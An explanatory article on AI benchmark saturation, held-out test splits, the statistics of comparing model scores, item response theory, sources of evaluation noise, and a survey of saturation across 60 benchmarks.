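# Benchmark Saturation and Held-Out Test Items: How to Tell When an AI Evaluation No Longer Separates Models

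## What saturation is and what held-out items are for

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and rules for running a model on them and marking the results. An item usually earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average mark, so a model that gets 1,740 of 2,000 items right scores 87%. A scorer, which can be a simple program or another language model, assigns the marks. A program is enough for multiple-choice items, where only a letter has to match. Short written answers are harder to mark, since 0.5 and 1/2 may both be correct. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's model o3-mini to mark such answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*, their 2,500-question academic test.

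Developers use benchmark scores to track and advertise their progress. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model, released in November 2026, with its rivals and predecessors on fourteen benchmarks. Buyers look at scores alongside price and speed. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks the same model first of 74 on a composite score and last of 73 on cost per task.

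Safety teams have more at stake. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, once a model crosses a set threshold for automating AI research, the company must write up the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them. Test results are part of the evidence for whether a model has crossed that threshold. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), once several models approach perfect scores, a benchmark loses much of its value for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

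Benchmark scores also influence research. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark helped dry up AI funding for 25 years, and a neural network's win on the image test ImageNet in 2012 helped bring it back.

### MMLU and its successor

Researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy for new models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering a broad range of academic subjects, was once hard for the best models. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam in response to models passing 90% on it. They tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained after more than 70,000 logged attempts, and expert reviewers then cut the number further. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set of 2,500 questions, at 8.0%. Phan and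 colleagues acknowledge that the score was low partly by design, because they had filtered out questions that models could already answer.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score reached 74.2% in November 2026, as reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Comparing this with 8.0% is slightly unfair because the newer model could use tools such as web search, but tools probably account for a small part of the rise. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that shares the test's name and summarises Anthropic's results for that model.

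MMLU has been disappearing from developers' reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no reported MMLU score. The same paper warns that a missing score does not necessarily mean the test is saturated, since a developer may also drop a test because it is expensive or unflattering.

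### What counts as saturation

Discrimination is the ability of an item or a whole benchmark to separate stronger models from weaker ones. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer discriminates among the best models, meaning their scores are statistically alike, and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. This definition follows *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a saturation index from 0 to 1 that rises as the top scores cluster within their estimated error.

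Other researchers use simpler rules. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated once the leading models score above 90%, and *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) does so once more than half of the tested models score above 80%. These cut-offs can mislead. Suppose five models score 91%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99% on a test of 10,000 items. All five score above 90%, but the test still ranks them well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also offers a better measure, the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period, which falls towards zero as a test stops separating them.

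A small spread between the top scores is not enough to show saturation either. If the five best models all score between 40% and 41%, nobody can rank them, but they are still well below the ceiling. This is stagnation. The models may share a limitation, or the measurements may be too noisy. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnant benchmark can start separating models again when a new kind of model comes along. They also acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare.

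Reaching human level is a separate matter. If experts average 70% on a test and three models score 72%, 80% and 88%, all three have passed the experts and the test still discriminates. Nor does one very high score saturate a benchmark. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, an abstract-reasoning test, with 99.9%. The software vendor Vellum set this beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores that far apart are the opposite of a cluster. (The 99.9% is itself in dispute: noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts it with the 63% that the test's own makers measured.)

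Whether a benchmark can show differences also depends on which models are tested. *SimGuide* (2026) compared several ways of describing a user's preferences to a model that plans tasks for that user. The benchmark showed a clear difference in all five comparisons with the weakest of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, but in only three with GPT-4o and two with the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newest models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Success rates on that network separate the older model from the two newest but can't rank the two newest against each other.

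A saturated benchmark still has some uses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests treating it as a coarse filter. A model that scores 60% where the leaders score 97% is probably worse, even if the benchmark can't rank the leaders.

### Saturation and mastery

Saturation can be a good sign. If a benchmark properly measures a clearly defined skill, and the best models all score near the top because they have that skill, the benchmark has served its purpose and the task is close to solved. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation neutral in itself. It becomes a problem when people infer mastery from the scores alone.

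*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four close variants. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%, which looks like saturation. The researchers then counted a family as passed only if the model got every variant right on every try. Under this rule, the same five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter scoring widened the spread from 2 points to about 12 without any new items.

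Models with identical scores can also differ in what they could do on harder material. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used items that the three best older models had all answered correctly and kept only the newer models' correct answers, so every newer model had in effect a perfect score. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how each model had reached its answers. Predictions based on these comparisons estimated the newer models' ability on harder items with about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assigned each of them the older models' average ability. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten historical tests, but it worked often enough to show that models tied at 100% can differ in ability.

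A benchmark measures only the abilities its items test. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

### Four reasons why scores cluster

Scores can bunch together near the top because the items are too easy, answers have leaked, items or scorers are faulty, or there are too few items. The remedy depends on the cause; writing harder questions, for example, won't fix a scorer that marks right answers wrong.

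High scores on a benchmark may just mean that its items are easy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 models on SNIPS, a set of short requests whose purpose the model has to identify, and 32 of them scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4%, even though its aggregate score in the study was only 0.208. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether SNIPS is so easy that even a weak model does well, which is the more obvious explanation, or whether BLOOM-7B had seen the answers.

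Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. It lets a model recall answers it could not have worked out, which raises weak models' scores towards those of strong ones. Two comparisons can help detect it. The public–private gap is a model's score on public items minus its score on items kept from developers. A twin test is a new set of items written to match the old ones in content and difficulty; if scores drop on the twin, the old scores were probably inflated. Models with web access can also look up answers during the test. For Claude Mythos Preview's run on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the exam and marked as wrong any answers retrieved from such sources.

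Faulty items and scoring errors lower a benchmark's effective ceiling, which is the highest score a fully capable model could fairly earn. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of items, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 95%. Several excellent models scoring just below the effective ceiling appear to have reached the same limit of ability, when flaws in the test are limiting their scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, contained tests that rejected working solutions.

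The last cause is having too few items. On a benchmark of 50 items, each item counts for two percentage points. A model that can solve 93% of such problems will on average beat one that can solve 90% by only one and a half items, and differences due to chance can easily be larger than that. On 5,000 items, the same two models would differ by 150 items on average, which is enough to separate them.

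### Three jobs for data kept aside

Machine-learning researchers have long kept test data separate from training data. With benchmarks, people tend to use the term "held-out" for data set aside for any of three different purposes.

A held-out set consists of items kept from model developers. One use for it is to check scores on the public split, the part of a benchmark that anyone can read. If a model does much better on the public split than on comparable held-out items, something has inflated its public score. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues published 2,500 questions and kept a private set for this purpose. The public questions are still the benchmark's reported set, meaning the items on which published scores are computed.

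Evaluators can also report scores on held-out items directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses a private test set for its verified evaluations, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts.

The last use of held-out items is to calibrate the scorer. A calibration set contains model answers that people have marked, and it is kept separate from the reported set. Researchers use it to choose and tune the scorer before relying on it to mark answers that no person will check.

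Suppose the makers of an invented benchmark have written 1,000 items and want to do all three. They might divide them like this:

| Part | Items | Who can read them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public split | 500 | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Held-out set for checking | 100 | The makers | Occasional comparison with public scores |
| Held-out set for reporting | 300 | The makers | Official scores |
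| Items for the calibration set | 100 | The makers and human markers | Choosing and tuning the scorer |

The makers assign items to the four parts at random. If they kept the hardest items private, every model would score lower on the private items than on the public ones, even a model that had never seen the public ones.

Suppose Model A scores 90% on the public split and 78% on the checking items, a gap of 12 points, while Model B scores 84% and 83%, a gap of one point. A's public score looks inflated, either because of contamination or because its developers tuned it to the public items. On the 300 reported items, A scores 79% and B scores 83%. A no longer has the six-point lead it had on the public split, but a four-point difference on 300 items is too small to say with any confidence that B is better.

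To tune the scorer, the makers run five other models on the 100 calibration items and have people mark all 500 answers. They then try several scorers with different instructions and choose the one that agrees with the human marks most often, say on 480 of the 500. If they had tuned it on answers from the reported set, they would have fitted it to the quirks of those answers, and its error rate there would look lower than it would be for the next model tested. They would also have seen which adjustments helped which model, and could have been tempted to favor one.

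Keeping items secret addresses only leaks, one of the four causes. The 300 hidden items can be as easy and as full of mistakes as the public ones. This may be part of why Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate later than public ones, though only four of their 60 were private. Reporting scores on 300 items instead of all 1,000 also makes each item worth a third of a percentage point rather than a tenth, so two models have to be further apart before the benchmark can separate them.

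## Statistical theory: when a difference between two scores is real

In the invented example above, Model A scored 79% and Model B scored 83% on the 300 reported items. That four-point gap was too small to show that B was better. A short formula gives how large the gap needed to be.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a benchmark's items are drawn at random from a much larger pool of similar items, and a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly. Its mark on any one item is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1−p. The variance measures the mark's spread as the average squared distance from its mean, which is p. A right answer is 1−p above the mean and a wrong one is p below it, so the variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p).

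The variances of independent marks add up, so the number of right answers on n items has a variance of np(1−p). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves p(1−p)/n. Taking the square root gives the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the score and p:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval for this model runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

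If two such models take separate sets of 500 items, the variances of their scores add again, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if equally good models would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points here. With 50 items per model, each score's standard error is 5.7 points and the threshold is about 16 points. For A and B, with 300 items, it was a little over 6 points.

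These thresholds apply to the measured gap. A model with a true lead of 5 points would pass the 5-point threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured lead as to widen it. A model needs a true lead of about 7 points to pass it 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of items a benchmark needs to detect a given lead. With made-up but plausible inputs, detecting a 3-point lead 80% of the time takes 969 items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

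The analysis above treats the test items as a sample from a wider universe of similar items. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on that universe generalized accuracy and performance on the items in the test benchmark accuracy. The standard error above measures uncertainty in the estimate of generalized accuracy. Someone who only wants to know how many of these particular 500 bugs a model can fix doesn't have to account for chance in which items were selected.

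The simple standard error is also accurate only if the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models to account for such groups. The corrected standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test, and nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which repeats the same school maths problems in many languages.

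### Comparing models item by item

Two models are usually tested on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. Both tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones, so much of the random variation from sampling the items affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the items that one model passes and the other fails can separate them.

If Models C and D disagree on 40 of 500 items, with only C right on 26 and only D right on 14, C leads by 12 items, or 2.4 percentage points. The standard error of this lead can be calculated by scoring each item +1 if only C got it right, −1 if only D did, and 0 otherwise. The mean of the squared scores is 40/500, or 0.08. Subtracting the square of the mean score (0.024²) leaves a variance of 0.079, so the standard error is √(0.079/500), or about 1.3 points. If the models had each scored around 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard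 error would have been about 2.5 points. Comparing them item by item roughly halves the error, which would otherwise take about four times as many items.

C's lead is still only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the required 1.96. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as C's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. If C had won one more of the disputed items, making the split 27 to 13, its lead would have been significant.

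Real models gain less from pairing than C and D, but the gain is still useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For models scoring 80% on 500 items, that standard error is 1.8 points, so the difference between a typical pair has to be 3.5 points to be statistically significant, instead of 5 without pairing. The rule implies that such a pair disagrees on about 80 items, twice as many as C and D.

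A small difference between two scores can be stronger evidence than a larger one if it comes from more questions. In a worked example of Miller's, a fictional model beats its rival by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems and loses by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems. Only the maths difference is statistically significant.

Despite these advantages, paired errors are awkward to put on a leaderboard, because each one belongs to a pair of models and a leaderboard has one row per model. Wang proposes that benchmark makers either calculate the errors for all pairs or publish every model's result on every item so that others can.

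### Less room near the ceiling

The quantity p(1−p) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 100%, so a high score has a smaller standard error than a middling one. That might seem to help a benchmark as models approach the top, but the room above them shrinks faster. Halving the share of wrong answers halves the room left and cuts the standard error by only about 30%. On 500 items, for two models tested separately:

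| Score | Standard error | Difference needed | Room left | Room divided by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 20 points | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.3 points | 3.7 points | 10 points | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.0 point | 2.7 points | 5 points | 1.9 |

The last column is a low estimate, because the difference needed for significance shrinks as scores rise. If each step up from 80% is just large enough to be significant, the next scores are about 84.7%, 88.9%, 92.5%, 95.4%, 97.7%, 99.2% and 100%, which makes seven steps. There are four steps from 90% and three from 95%. If faulty items lower the effective ceiling to 96%, only one of the four steps above 90% remains.

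The formula is also least reliable for scores near 100%. If a model gets all 50 items of a small test right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model could never fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 items for models with known true accuracy. Even at 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

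Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that gives sensible ranges for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 50 items on a test correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%, so the model might still fail one such item in fourteen. They agree that the simple formula is adequate for tests with thousands of items.

### Item response theory

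So far every item has counted the same. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each item a curve of its own. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability θ passes an item with probability

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point.

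On an item with a = 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 50% of the time, and a model one unit stronger passes 73% of the time. Models three and four units above the difficulty pass 95% and 98% of the time. Both pairs differ by one unit of ability, but the gap in pass rates is 23 percentage points for the first pair and only 3 for the second.

The noise drops too, so the two effects have to be weighed against each other. The slope of the curve, aP(1−P), is the rate at which results change with ability, and the variance of a single mark is P(1−P). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the item's information:

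I(θ) = a²P(1−P)

Information describes how precisely an item measures a model's ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that it reaches its maximum, a²/4, when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. Doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples its information, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

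An item that half of comparable models pass has P(1−P) = 0.25. An item that 98% of them pass has P(1−P) = 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so with equal discrimination the easier item carries about a thirteenth as much information. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items at the 50% level therefore measure ability as precisely as about 1,300 items at the 98% level. This is why a large benchmark can become useless for ranking the best models while still ranking weaker ones well.

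*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found the same pattern using fitted statistical models. It estimated how much information benchmark items provide at five levels of ability, from the weakest model to the strongest. At every level, a large share of items appeared to provide almost none, and the problem was worst at the two extremes.

Hofmann and colleagues used information to choose items. After a model answers each item, their method updates the estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that level. They tested it on snapshots of models taken during training, when ability should be rising. With ten items per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.76, against 0.48 for an earlier way of choosing ten items, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the method only chooses among a benchmark's existing items,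 it can't help once even the hardest of them are too easy.

It also depends on good estimates of a and b. A school exam may have many thousands of test takers, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Estimates are probably least precise for the hardest items, since few models are strong enough to answer them correctly.

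Wang is more sceptical, arguing that models' answers vary so much from one attempt to the next that a handful of items can't give a reliable signal. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) addressed this variation by collecting a lot of data. They gave 820 problems to 53 set-ups, nearly all of them combinations of a model and a level of reasoning effort, generally with five attempts per problem, and had five scorers mark the answers. Most of the resulting 95% intervals extended only about 0.05 either side of the estimate, on an ability scale where the leaderboard spans roughly 3 units. Even so, they advise against drawing strong conclusions from gaps smaller than about 0.1.

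### Repeated runs, prompts and scorers

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard error of a single run already includes this variation, combined with the variation from the choice of test items. Running the test several times lets evaluators estimate the two separately.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs of coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them read files and run commands. They tested three models with two such programs at two randomness settings, running each set-up ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. If an old agent scores 31% in a single run and a new one scores 33%, the new agent may be no better.

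Repeated runs still differed when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests caused small differences, which then grew. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then produced different plans for searching the code; one run fixed the bug and the other put its new code in the wrong place. The setting also changed what was being tested. One agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

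Averaging over runs works better. Making K attempts at each item divides the variance that comes from the answers by K. In one of Miller's examples, going from one attempt to ten on a 198-item test cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that for pairs of models the answers usually contribute more noise than the choice of items, so averaging can reduce the total noise substantially. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a difference between typical models must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

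Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that at the typical level of noise in their data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Repeating runs can show which agent is better on the 500 tasks tested, but not how the agents would do on a different 500, however many runs there are.

The formula leaves out noise that affects all the items together. Rewording the prompt or using a lenient scorer can shift a model's scores across the whole test. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding items does not reduce this noise, so the usual intervals become less trustworthy as a benchmark grows.

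Suppose, for example, that a model scores around 80% and the choice of prompt typically shifts its score by 1 point. On 500 items, the usual 95% interval extends 3.5 points either side of the score and will contain the model's average over all reasonable prompts about 91% of the time. On 10,000 items, the interval shrinks to 0.8 points either side, but the prompt still shifts the score by 1 point, so the interval contains that average only about 53% of the time.

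Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If that applied to the 500-item example, the true standard error would be between 3.0 and 4.5 points instead of 1.8. Using the same prompt for both models removes only part of the problem, because the wording may suit one model better than the other.

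Settings can affect measured ability as much as the choice of model. Patel and colleagues found that ability in several model families differed by 0.6 to 0.9 units between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, at least as much as the gap between neighbouring families at the top.

### Anthropic's experiment on computing set-ups

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to complete tasks such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. When Anthropic ran version 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

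The difference came from how strictly each system enforced resource limits. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a task down the moment it exceeded that amount, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports how resource limits affected a model's score. Engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same surrounding software under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

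Most of that gain came after the limit passed three times the recommended resources. Up to that point, the score moved only within the margin of noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Going from there to no cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed under the same limit, so agents on machines with different limits are in effect taking different tests.

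Anthropic repeated the comparison on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Giving the tasks five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A smaller effect is expected here because these tasks need less memory. On Terminal-Bench, other Anthropic models' scores moved in the same direction, but by varying amounts. Anthropic had not rigorously tested other developers' models, so the 6 points are best read as an example of how large the effect can get.

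It advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which gives every task an eight-hour time limit.

### A checklist for lost discrimination

Four signals suggest that a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. They appear in stagnation as well as saturation, so an evaluator also has to check how far the scores are from the effective ceiling.

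- The top models' confidence intervals overlap. Snorkel AI lists the ten best entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which run from 77.3% to 84.7%. The leader's interval overlaps those of six of the nine entries below it, though not that of the tenth. The real overlap is probably greater, since Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's makers for basing their intervals on run-to-run noise alone. Overlap is a warning and not a proof of a tie: at 80% on 500 items, two intervals overlap until the scores are 7 points apart, although 5 points is already significant and a paired comparison may need less.

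- The ranking changes when the items do. To check, draw 500 items at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, rescore both models on that draw, and do this thousands of times. With C and D's 26-to-14 split, C would fail to come out ahead in about 3% of the draws. With a split of 22 to 18, D would lead in about a quarter of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, blame such instability on items with low discrimination. Noisy measurement can cause it too. Wang compared two training runs whose order often reversed when each was resampled separately. Pairing the items put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive snapshots raised it to 3.5.

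- Nearly every item is one that all the top models pass or all of them fail. If they all pass 420 of 500 items and all fail another 30, the remaining 50 decide the ranking, and the benchmark has the resolving power of a 50-item test. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers count a task as saturated when every model class in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. They had already reported when launching Terminal-Bench 3.0 that many tasks were saturated and that leaderboard entries had bunched into a narrow range. Items that every model fails may simply be hard, or they may be broken.

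- New models improve by less than the same model varies between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so a 1-point gain from a single run of each agent is no evidence of progress. If the gain disappears when both agents have had enough runs, the benchmark can't separate them. If it holds up, the benchmark still discriminates, and the single-run scores were too noisy to show it.

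## A survey of 60 benchmarks: how common saturation is and what predicts it

The four signals above help an evaluator check one benchmark. To learn how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, and which kinds saturate first, we need to apply the same measure to many of them. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues surveyed the history of AI benchmarks in 2022 and found that saturation was common, but they didn't define it numerically or analyse its causes. Akhtar and colleagues attempted both for 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

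### Choosing and describing the benchmarks

According to the slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues took the benchmarks from major developers' technical reports. They also searched for the most-cited recent papers on evaluating language models and found 186 papers, but only two benchmarks they had missed. The 60 benchmarks had been out for between one and 114 months. The researchers acknowledge that the selection may favour widely used tests, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

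For each benchmark, annotators recorded 14 properties, including its age, how many items it had, who wrote them, whether the answers were public, and what faults other researchers had found in it. The entries then went through a second round of review.

The researchers also copied the scores of the top five models from public leaderboards. Many leaderboards are slow to add new models, and two leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or scorers. The researchers preferred leaderboards that were prominent, recent and verified, but say inconsistencies remain.

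### The saturation index step by step

The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error in measuring that gap. For example, if the best model scores 80% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 77%, the index compares the 3-point gap with the measurement error for a test of that size.

1. Replace the number of items, n, with an effective size of n^0.5, its square root. For 500 items, the effective size is 22.4.
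2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, using the formula for separately tested models with the effective size in place of n. Here it is √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 22.4), or about 12.3 points.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised spread, R. Here R = 3 / 12.3 = 0.24.
4. Calculate exp(−R²), which is the index. Here it is exp(−0.06) = 0.94.

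If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and to 0.02 when it equals two. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high, so saturation in the example is very high.

The square root in the first step greatly affects the index. If the formula uses all 500 items instead, the same scores give a standard error of 2.6 points, an R of 1.16 and an index of 0.26, which counts as low.

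The survey's appendix gives the figures for five benchmarks. The last column below shows what the index would be without the square root.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Index with the full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
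| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

MATH-500 consists of competition maths problems, and its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This is a very clear case of saturation. The default index also indicates saturation, but it would drop to 0.14 with the full test size.

### How common saturation is

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. That is 48%. The benchmarks were a mixed lot, and Akhtar and colleagues tested six expectations about which would saturate sooner:

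| Expected to saturate sooner | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written partly or wholly by machines | 24 by experts, 18 crowdsourced, 13 mixed, 5 synthetic | Expert-written tests did best at similar ages; synthetic tests also did well but were recent |
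| Tests with fixed answer choices | 28 with choices, 31 with free answers | No clear difference |
| Older and more popular tests | All 60 | A weak rise with age; no clear effect of popularity once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No clear difference |

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% (12 of 22) of those older than 60 months. The average index also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. If two of the 12 saturated older benchmarks had scored just under the cut-off, the figure for that group would have been 45.5%, and most of the difference between the groups would have disappeared.

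Age had a stronger effect when the researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several properties at once. Age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but a model with this many properties can fit 60 benchmarks closely without predicting new ones well.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that age matters because developers keep optimising their models against the same fixed test, though they note that their analysis can't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that models have improved. A test written in 2018 and kept private since then would probably be too easy for today's best models, even if nobody had trained on it or tuned a prompt for it.

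Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. After the researchers controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, which could easily be chance. Saturation was even more weakly linked to how fast citations were growing and how often developers reported the benchmark.

Age also complicates the comparison between benchmarks with and without known faults. Researchers had documented problems such as wrong answers or contamination in 40 of the benchmarks. These were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Faults might contribute to saturation, for instance by giving models shortcuts, but people have also had more time to find faults in older tests.

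### Expert-written items and larger tests

The most encouraging result for benchmark makers is that benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Some, such as ARC-AGI and the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, had gone a long time without saturating. The paper's abstract presents this as a main finding, but the body contains only the weaker claim that expert-driven design "may improve robustness", because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older as a group.

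Difficulty could also explain the result. Experts can write questions that most people can't answer, and the regression had no measure of how hard each benchmark was at release. If difficulty, rather than expert authorship, delays saturation, hiring experts to write easy questions won't help. An out-of-date leaderboard could also make an old benchmark look less saturated than it is. If nobody has entered the newest models, the listed scores may still be well spread out.

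Larger tests had lower saturation indices, as expected statistically, but this is partly because the formula always gives a larger test a lower index for the same gap in scores. In the example with scores of 80% and 77%, the index would be 0.97 on 100 items, 0.94 on 500 and 0.77 on 10,000. It would fall below 0.7, the cut-off for high saturation, at about 18,000 items.

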